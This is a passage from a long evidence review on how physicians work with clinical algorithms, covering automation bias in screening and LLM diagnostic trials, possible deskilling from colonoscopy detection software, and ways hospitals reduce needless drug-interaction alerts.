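The reading workload fell by 44%. The most important result for automation bias is the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. If radiologists had relied on the AI and overlooked many cancers it failed to mark, some women with missed cancers would have developed symptoms before their next appointment. Interval cancers did not become more common, and the small decrease could be chance.

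MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme, so it can't show how often an individual radiologist missed a cancer because the AI had missed it. The extra cancers found may have outnumbered any such errors. The trial also didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and some may never have needed treatment.

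### Rejecting good advice

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier, radiologists did not benefit on average from AI predictions, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read. An ambiguous shadow may mislead both the radiologist and the software, so their agreement should be less reassuring than agreement between two unrelated tests. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist use the AI's prediction.

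A large British study shows the benefits and drawbacks of rejecting an AI's advice. In NHS breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and other readers settle disagreements in a step called arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI for 45,602 past screenings and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months.

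The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged. Thirteen had cancers that the original screening found. The other 80 had cancers that were found between screenings or at the next one, so following the AI might have found them earlier. The first reader and the AI together had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, but only 8.8% were still flagged after arbitration.

The arbitrators had reasons for their decisions. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so anyone who checked the mark would have found no cancer there. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms on file, compared with half of all women who went to arbitration in the AI group. Readers often said the earlier images had changed their decision. Extra context usually helps physicians, but here it may sometimes have led readers to mistake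 a cancer for an old, harmless feature.

Arbitration also raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. By these figures, it spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall but missed about 117 cancers that at least one of the two reads had flagged, or one cancer for every 33 recalls avoided. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many of those cancers were treatable and would have become more dangerous by the time they were diagnosed. The programme could not have recalled everyone the AI flagged, so some filter was necessary.

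Radiologists can also be more suspicious of AI than of each other. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The four were about twice as likely to correct a wrong first reading if it came from the AI, mostly by removing false marks, but they also dismissed 13 correct marks.

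The radiologists removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large calcium deposits, which are usually easy to recognise as harmless, but only 21% of those on benign masses. Radiologists can confidently reject a mark when they know what the feature is, but a benign mass that the software marks as cancer may well look like cancer to them too.

### Trials of language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. After adjustment, physicians with access to the model scored 2 points higher, but the confidence interval ran from −4 to 8, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

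The researchers suggested that physicians had asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test these explanations. If GPT-4's advice to physicians had been as good as the answers it gave on its own, a physician who copied it would have outscored nearly all her colleagues. In that case, many physicians must have missed or rejected useful advice.

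*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, changed how physicians and the model worked together. Seventy clinicians used a customised GPT system. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The clinicians gained much more than in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but there was still no sign that they improved on the AI's own answers.

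The task also matters. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case. Physicians may not have that extra time when many patients are waiting.

People with less expertise usually gain more from a model's suggestions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on three cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. They also outperformed the model alone, though the trial was small. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists,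 and much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

Bad advice from newer models can still mislead physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians trained in AI who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The physicians could evidently use a warning about doubtful advice, but many did not recognise such advice without one.

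All these trials used written or simulated cases, and much less evidence comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the visit with notes on patients who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's output wholesale but is equally consistent with their ignoring it.

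### What is it worth to override a more accurate model?

An override improves a decision only if the model is wrong and the physician is right. As models improve, physicians have fewer errors to correct but no fewer chances to reject good advice. The table shows how much correct advice a physician can reject before her overrides do more harm than good, if she catches half of the model's errors and all errors are equally serious.

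| Model's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Correct advice she can reject before she lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 1.0% |

A model that is 98% accurate is rarely wrong, so most of the outputs a physician flags as errors will actually be correct unless she almost never flags a correct one. Alerts about a rare disease have the same problem.

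In the lung pathology trial, pathologists gave the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings where the software was wrong. The overall accuracy implies that they gave a wrong diagnosis in roughly 350 of the 5,144 readings, or 7%, where it was right. They rejected the software's answer about 375 times and were right about one time in 14. If they had always accepted its answer, their accuracy would have been 97.7% instead of 91.7%. Rejecting right advice caused almost four times as many of their errors as following wrong advice.

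This result comes from only eight pathologists at one hospital, and a model's accuracy can change when it is used elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that Google's mammography AI was more sensitive than the first human reader in past NHS screenings (54.1% compared with 43.7%), with slightly lower specificity. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed enough that they had to recalibrate its threshold. A physician who had learned to accept all of the model's outputs would struggle to notice such a change, although individual cases might not reveal it anyway, as with the Epic sepsis score.

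Some errors are much more serious than others, so it can make sense for a physician to override even a very accurate model to investigate further. The physician needs much more confidence to reject the model's warning of cancer.

A physician's best reason to disagree with a model is a fact the model doesn't have, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg. The pathologists saw the same slides as the software, so they had little to add except a second reading, which was less accurate. Written cases give a model a similar advantage, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which findings to include. None of these trials measured how often a physician at the bedside would be right to override a strong model because of information it didn't have.

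## Does working with algorithms weaken unaided skill?

Working with an algorithm may weaken a physician's unaided skill, but the evidence is thin and mostly concerns one task, finding growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found that experienced physicians in Poland detected fewer growths without AI after they had started using it than before. A Japanese study and a Norwegian trial found no lasting decline.

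Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician once had. It differs from automation bias, which misleads a physician while the software is running. A radiologist who accepts the software's incorrect mark on an image may still read images as well as ever without it.

### How could an algorithm weaken a skill?

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist advances a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the colon, then withdraws it slowly while searching the wall for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the camera's video around anything that resembles a polyp.

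If the software's box often appears before an endoscopist has noticed the polyp, she gets less practice at noticing polyps. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who trust the boxes may spend less effort watching every frame and more exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which polyps matter. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills they need when the software is absent or wrong.

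An endoscopist may also search less actively with software. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, take this to mean that endoscopists wait for the software's boxes instead of looking for polyps. The habit could persist when the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that people who rely on software become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it.

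The algorithm could give an endoscopist either less or more feedback on her unaided skill. If it draws a box around a polyp as soon as the polyp comes into view, she can't tell whether she would have found it herself, so she learns less about her weaknesses. But if it marks a polyp she had already passed over, she learns of a mistake she would never otherwise have discovered.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, hypothesise that a physician who reads a fluent AI diagnosis first will evaluate it without working out her own. Over time she might become worse at thinking of possible diagnoses, even if she could still judge someone else's. Aviation offers a partial parallel. According to Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but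 weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

These mechanisms predict different patterns, although no study has tested them against one another.

| Mechanism | What should happen to unaided work | What should happen once the algorithm is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Less practice | A slow decline, steepest in those who use the algorithm most | Slow recovery with practice |
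| Less active search | A decline within weeks | Quick recovery, once the physician stops expecting marks |
| Lost feedback | Little decline at first, but slower improvement, especially in trainees | Improvement resumes |
| Work reduced to checking | Fewer diagnoses proposed, with little change in judging those of others | Recovery with practice at unaided diagnosis |

### What would a fair test compare?

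A test of deskilling has to measure clinicians with the algorithm off, ideally both before they start using it and afterwards. Even then, a change could come from something else that happened in between. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, therefore define a "skilling effect" that compares two groups at the same moment:

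skilling effect = unaided performance of clinicians who have been using the algorithm − unaided performance of clinicians who never had it

A negative skilling effect means deskilling. Suppose a trainee's unaided detection rate rises from 30% to 36% during a year with AI, while the rate for similar trainees without AI rises from 30% to 40%. She has improved, but by 4 percentage points less than they have, so the skilling effect is −4 percentage points.

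To measure this effect, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some clinicians to have the algorithm throughout a trial, others to go without it, and the rest to gain or lose it at different, randomly chosen times. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm. None of the colonoscopy studies discussed below used their proposed design.

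### What did the Polish study find?

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years in practice. The centres introduced polyp-detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of the larger ACCEPT trial. From then on, the AI processor switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so endoscopists could not reserve the software for difficult patients.

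The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give endoscopists time to get used to it. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (or, in this study, a cancer).

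| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the software arrived | After it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

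Margondai and colleagues report an objection that the other measures would be expected to fall significantly if skill had really declined, and they did not. This objection is weak for the number of adenomas found, which also fell by a fifth and narrowly missed significance (P = 0.071). Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall at all, but these are mostly larger, and an endoscopist whose attention slips will probably miss small growths first.

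Endoscopists with decades of experience are unlikely to have lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months through lack of practice, especially as they still did 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI after the software was introduced, compared with 795 before. If the software caused the decline, less active searching is a more plausible explanation than lost knowledge.

### Did the endoscopists change, or their patients?

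AI use was assigned by date, but only after the software had arrived. The comparison that suggests deskilling is between two periods, autumn and winter, and patients were not randomly assigned to them.

Patients seen after the introduction were younger than those seen before it (median age 59 compared with 62), which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men (45.4% compared with 38.0%), which should raise it. These differences roughly cancel out, and adjusting for age group and sex barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69.

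A less visible change in the patients is harder to rule out. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for the year. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Patients who came off a waiting list in January may have had fewer adenomas than those examined in October. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they could only crudely adjust for this.

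Rosenbluth suggests in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that endoscopists doing twice as many procedures may have paid less attention to each. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the extra ones at least partly replaced screening, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen by much less than that. The researchers had no data on how long each endoscopist spent withdrawing the camera, which would help show whether they paid less attention.

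The fall was also uneven. The paper's totals imply these rates for each centre:

| Centre | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the overall rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, which chance could more easily explain. The five female endoscopists' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped only from 25.2% to 22.4%. There is no obvious reason why software would affect women so much more. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may have contributed, since an unusually high rate in one period tends to be lower in the next. That could explain why rates fell most at the centres that started highest, but it explains the fall in the overall average only if the overall rate was unusually high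 that autumn.

The colonoscopies *with* AI are a more useful clue because their detection rate, 25.3%, was also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be chance. If endoscopists had only become less attentive without the software's boxes, the boxes should have made up for it on AI days. An earlier randomised trial had found that this software raised detection by a relative 20% or so, which would have lifted 28.4% to about 34%. If the winter patients simply had a fifth fewer adenomas to find, the expected rates would be about 22% without AI and 27% with it, close to the observed rates.

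Deskilling could still explain the same numbers if endoscopists inspected the bowel wall less thoroughly on all days, because software can only mark what the camera shows. The study cannot distinguish this from a change in the patients. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues describe the work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

### Why did studies in Japan and Norway find no decline?

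*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the centre's endoscopy rooms had detection software, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

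Researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when an endoscopist does better than a target and falls when she does worse. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was introduced improved even in the rooms without AI. Those who started below 25% showed no significant improvement or decline there.

Three years, unlike three months, is long enough for a slow loss of skill to appear, but endoscopists could also improve for other reasons in that time. The centre had no comparable group working entirely without AI, so its endoscopists might have improved even more without the software, as in the invented example of the trainee.

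The results started a separate argument about which growths endoscopists find. In their 2026 letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East pointed out that endoscopists in the Japanese study had found more large adenomas and cancers without AI. They suggested that the AI's boxes distract endoscopists with trivial polyps.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues attribute the difference to small numbers and to patient differences that the matching missed. They report 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, and an endoscopist is unlikely to overlook so many growths of that size because of a few on-screen boxes. The evidence on high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind, is less clear than the letters suggest. The reply gives rates of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts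 are 79 and 72, which would give almost the same rate if the groups were equal in size.

If the rooms without AI received sicker patients, and this difference between the rooms grew over the three years, it could also have hidden a decline in skill. A constant difference would not have hidden one, because the study looked at change over time.

The closest attempt to repeat the Polish study is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three consecutive phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

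| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before AI. The less experienced group seems to have kept half of its gain, but its patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjusting for the endoscopist, patient differences and other factors, the researchers found no sign of a lasting gain.

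For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely on this measure, but a loss of three or four points remains possible.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians no longer had it. A physician who has stopped expecting the AI's boxes may soon start searching properly again. Such a recovery would fit a change in search habits much better than a loss of knowledge, because habits should reverse quickly. If timing is the explanation, the Norwegian trial also did not cover the situation most hospitals are in, where the software stays but is occasionally unavailable.

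Two other differences may matter as much. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which AI mostly helps endoscopists find and which they would probably miss first if their attention slipped. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they had never come to depend on AI, losing it would have had little effect on their performance.

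### Is the benefit with AI larger than the loss without it?

A loss of unaided skill matters less to patients if the software is nearly always on and adds more detections than the lost skill takes away. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Most of the additional polyps found are tiny, and the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether removing them prevents deaths. It also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), a randomised trial at centres where detection was already high, AI did not significantly raise the adenoma detection rate. Endoscopists using AI found more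 adenomas per procedure, but did not find more advanced adenomas.

The Polish result could also mean that such trials exaggerate the benefit. Many of them compare colonoscopies that the same endoscopists perform with and without AI. If using AI makes those endoscopists worse without it, their unaided detection rate falls and the software looks better than it is. In the Polish centres, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates were lower than before the centres introduced the software.

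A large American study avoids this problem because its comparison group never received the software. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the health system for US veterans. According to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), 42 randomly selected facilities received the devices and 97 did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of 4.9 percentage points between the two changes. The benefit did not depend on how long endoscopists had been in practice.

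This gain is smaller than the average in the randomised trials, as expected if those trials exaggerate the benefit, though the veterans' facilities also started with unusually high rates. But it is still a gain over physicians whom AI had never influenced. Deskilling alone is therefore less likely to explain the low rate on AI days in Poland, and it is more likely that the Polish patients had changed.

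If both effects are real, the balance depends on how often the software is on. Let *f* be the share of colonoscopies with AI, *G* the gain in detection when it is on and *L* the loss when it is off, both compared with endoscopists who have never used it. The overall change is:

*f* × *G* − (1 − *f*) × *L*

If detection rises 5 points in colonoscopies with AI and falls 6 points in those without it, overall detection improves only when AI is used in more than 55% of colonoscopies (6 ÷ 11). A hospital that equipped every room would gain the full 5 points, but one that equipped only a third of its rooms would find fewer adenomas than before it bought the software.

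*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each extra percentage point in the detection rate was associated with about 3% fewer cancers appearing between colonoscopies. Henry and East argue that the rate predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly an endoscopist inspects the bowel. When the software draws a box around a tiny polyp already in view, it raises the rate without making the inspection more thorough. If they are right, a fall in the rate caused by careless searching could harm patients more than an equal rise caused by the software would help them.

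### What happens to people who learn with AI?

Trainees have less skill to lose, but they may never learn a skill if an algorithm does the work during their training. Xu and colleagues call this never-skilling and distinguish it from mis-skilling, in which a physician absorbs the algorithm's errors. They acknowledge that the evidence for deskilling and never-skilling is still early and largely conceptual.

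Mis-skilling could happen in colonoscopy if trainees learn to ignore what the software doesn't mark. Sessile serrated lesions are flat growths that are hard to see and can also lead to cancer. The devices in the veterans' study did not increase detection of these lesions. A trainee who learned what a polyp looks like mainly from the software's boxes might come to mistake them for normal bowel wall and overlook them with or without AI.

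Less experienced endoscopists find more adenomas while AI is on. Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. The endoscopists ranged from beginners to independent physicians with fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies. AI raised their adenoma detection rate by 6.9 percentage points, and by 8.2 points in the right side of the colon, where endoscopists more often miss growths. It made no difference to the detection of advanced adenomas. None of the trials tested the endoscopists without AI afterwards, so it is unclear whether they learned to recognise polyps themselves or only to look for the boxes AI draws around them.

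That distinction could affect a trainee's whole career. Altal and colleagues cite evidence that gastroenterology trainees' detection rates predict how well they perform after training, and that these rates improve little afterward. In another study, trainees needed about 450 procedures before they missed fewer than a quarter of adenomas. Calafiore quotes an editorial on the veterans' study which warns that trainees could come to depend on the software, and that their lack of skill could stay hidden until they had to work without it.

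Some results are more encouraging. A 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which Okumura and colleagues cite, linked starting endoscopy training with AI to better quality measures in trainees' later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective, so the trainees who started with AI may have differed from the others. The less experienced Norwegians did no worse after losing AI, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and had already learned the basics without AI.

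Radiology has a similar gap in the evidence. In Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), *Upskilling or deskilling?*, eight trainee radiologists scored disease severity on 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request, and with AI always visible. With AI they made fewer errors, agreed with one another 22% more, and resisted the software's larger errors. The study measured how trainees perform with AI support, but not what skill they retain without it.

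In a randomised experiment outside medicine, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant (Qazinform, *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*, 2026). On a later quiz about what they had learned, taken without AI, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%. The AI group had most trouble with questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill needed to check an algorithm. But the experiment covered a single task, and physicians train for years, so the result may not apply to them.

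Older tools have not always had this effect. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate, while a language model that proposes a diagnosis may do the part of the work that a trainee most needs to practise.

### Would anyone miss the lost skills?

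*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Robert Wachter, who investigated Pablo Garcia's overdose, thinks the bigger question is whether such a loss matters. He told Rosenbluth that new technology often makes old skills obsolete without harming anyone. Since the invention of the stethoscope, few physicians have been able to examine a heart or lungs as their eighteenth-century predecessors did, and patients are no worse off.

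Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replies that AI is different because people must oversee it for as long as it is in use. Unlike a stethoscope, an algorithm can become less accurate as a hospital's patients and equipment change, because developers train it on data from one period.

Ahmad's argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for individual physicians. As with the first Epic sepsis model, regular checks across thousands of patients would probably reveal a decline in the software's performance sooner than any one physician could, however skilled. Individual skill matters more when the software is unavailable or makes an obvious mistake about a particular patient.

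Unaided skill also matters for the parts of the job that the software doesn't do. The software can only mark polyps that appear on the screen, so an endoscopist still has to steer the camera behind every fold. If the software always spots small polyps in plain view, she could safely become slower at spotting them herself, but it could not compensate if she also became less thorough at exposing the bowel wall.

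### Do frequent alerts erode skill?

The claim that drug alerts or sepsis scores weaken physicians' skill is inferred from evidence on image-reading AI and other occupations. The colonoscopy studies did not measure prescribing or bedside diagnosis, and these tasks differ from colonoscopy in ways that make the inference uncertain.

A box on a colonoscopy video can point out a suspected polyp before the physician notices it herself. A drug alert usually appears after she has chosen a drug and a dose, so she still practises choosing. But she may get less practice at remembering which drugs interact, or at looking up a patient's kidney function before she orders. If the software has always caught such problems, she could come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that an order is safe.

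The closest parallel may come from accounting, where software also applies fixed rules to routine work. Qazinform describes a study of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When the software was gone, many had forgotten how to do certain routine tasks. A physician who had prescribed with drug-interaction checks since medical school might have similar trouble during a computer failure, though she could ask a pharmacist.

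Alert fatigue complicates this because it makes physicians rely less on the alerts. A physician who dismisses every drug-interaction alert unread loses the protection the alerts offer, but she gets as much practice at unaided prescribing as if the hospital had switched them off.

*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital and found a similar pattern within a single day.

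| Adenoma detection rate | First three procedures of the day | Fourth to seventh |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |

Ordinary tiredness should have lowered both rates, but only the rate with AI fell. Huang and colleagues suggest that endoscopists stopped responding to the boxes as the day went on. By the later procedures, they were doing about as well as they did without AI, which would mean they had lost the software's benefit but kept their unaided skill. The study did not record how endoscopists responded to individual boxes, and patients later in the day may have differed from earlier ones, so alert fatigue is only one possible explanation.

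A physician can also be both tired of alerts and reliant on them. She may dismiss the alerts that appear, because most are irrelevant, yet assume that no alert means no danger and so not look for problems herself. Frequent interruptions could also take time away from the thinking that develops physicians' judgement, particularly during training.

Alerts might instead teach physicians something, as one general practitioner in the review by Gani and colleagues found. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to measure exposure to alerts and unaided skill in the same people. They could randomly assign new physicians to receive either all of a hospital's drug alerts or only the most serious ones for a year, then give both groups the same prescribing cases without any alerts. Pharmacists would check every order during that year. In the test, the physicians who had received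 all the alerts should miss more of the dangerous orders if frequent alerts erode skill, and fewer if that general practitioner's experience is typical.

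## What reduces needless alerts and protects skill?

Hospitals can switch off half or more of some kinds of drug alert, and in a few studies clinicians responded better to the alerts that remained. There is less evidence on whether the important warnings are kept, and even less on how physicians can keep their unaided skill. A good remedy would reduce alerts while preserving both important warnings and skill, but most studies only count alerts. In the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues, 18 of the 44 studies dealt with ways to reduce alert fatigue, but few of the 44 looked at clinical outcomes.

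### When is it worth losing some correct alerts?

Suppose a physician receives 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are correct. Her hospital installs a filter that removes 70% of all alerts, including 5% of the correct ones.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 300 |
| Correct alerts | 100 | 95 |
| False alerts | 900 | 205 |
| Positive predictive value | 10% | 32% |

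At ten seconds per alert, the filter saves her almost two hours. Patients benefit only if she also heeds more of the correct alerts that remain, by enough to make up for the five she no longer sees. If *s* is the share of preventable harm that the lost alerts warned about, then:

response needed after filtering = response before filtering ÷ (1 − *s*)

| Correct alerts she heeded before | Needed if the lost alerts covered 5% of the harm | Needed if they covered 30% |
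|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 29% |
| 46% | 48% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | impossible |
| 98% | impossible | impossible |

Physicians in the Seoul emergency department followed 46% of relevant alerts. For them, this filter would be worth using if it raised that share by even three percentage points. It would not be worthwhile for a pharmacist who already catches 98% of real problems, or if the five lost alerts included the tenfold overdoses.

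A hospital can't easily check that a filter loses only 5% of correct alerts. In this example, the 700 removed alerts include five correct ones, so a reviewer who read the charts behind 100 of them would find none of the five about half the time. Reviewers would have to read several hundred charts to be reasonably sure, which may be one reason so few studies report the correct alerts a filter removed.

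### Ranking alerts by severity

Software can interrupt physicians only for the most dangerous problems and show the rest without interrupting, or not at all. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of alerts from 2004. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe interaction alerts at a hospital that ranked alerts by severity and 34% at one that did not. The 100% rate suggests that clinicians could not dismiss these alerts, like the hard stops in Brigham's old system, so the ranking itself may explain little of the difference.

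Ranking alerts by severity also fails if too many count as severe. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a study of one large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. Half of the alerts were for one combination, a newer oral blood thinner with an injected heparin, and many of these patients may have been switching from one to the other.

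Some high-severity alerts are wrong. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all labelled high-severity, and judged the content of 112 (17.3%) inappropriate. Twenty-eight of those warned of dangerously high potassium from products that contain very little of it, such as a laxative.

A hospital can improve its alerts by ranking drug interactions for its own patients. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) cites a panel that judged 38% of 148 potential interactions irrelevant in intensive care. In a trial that followed, nine Dutch intensive care units introduced alerts limited to high-risk interactions, starting in random order. Among 9,887 patients, the rate at which staff gave high-risk drug combinations fell by 12% after adjustment (95% confidence interval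 5% to 18%).

This trial is unusually good evidence that a short list of alerts can improve care. But four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so in those units it tested adding alerts rather than removing them. The main outcome was also the number of risky drug combinations, which don't always harm patients.

### Using what is already in the record

The simplest filter silences an alert that the same physician has already answered for the same patient. In the New York clinics, this would have removed about a third of the median clinician's drug alerts. The software should silence repeats only until a relevant test result, dose or diagnosis changes, because a dismissed warning can become important later, for example if the patient's kidneys fail.

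Other filters use laboratory values. Chou and colleagues describe a hospital that had warned physicians about every pair of drugs that can raise potassium. After it limited interruptive alerts to patients whose recent potassium was high, these alerts fell by 92.8%. The rate of high potassium did not change significantly, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.17 to 6.92, so the study could not rule out a large increase.

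Chou and colleagues wrote more detailed rules for eight drug interactions whose alerts physicians often overrode. One rule, for potassium supplements, depends on the patient's potassium level and the dose of the other drug. When they ran the rules on three months of hospital records, 1,584 of 3,020 alerts (52%) concerned patients who needed no special precautions. The share ranged from under 1% for warfarin with antidepressants to 100% for two other combinations.

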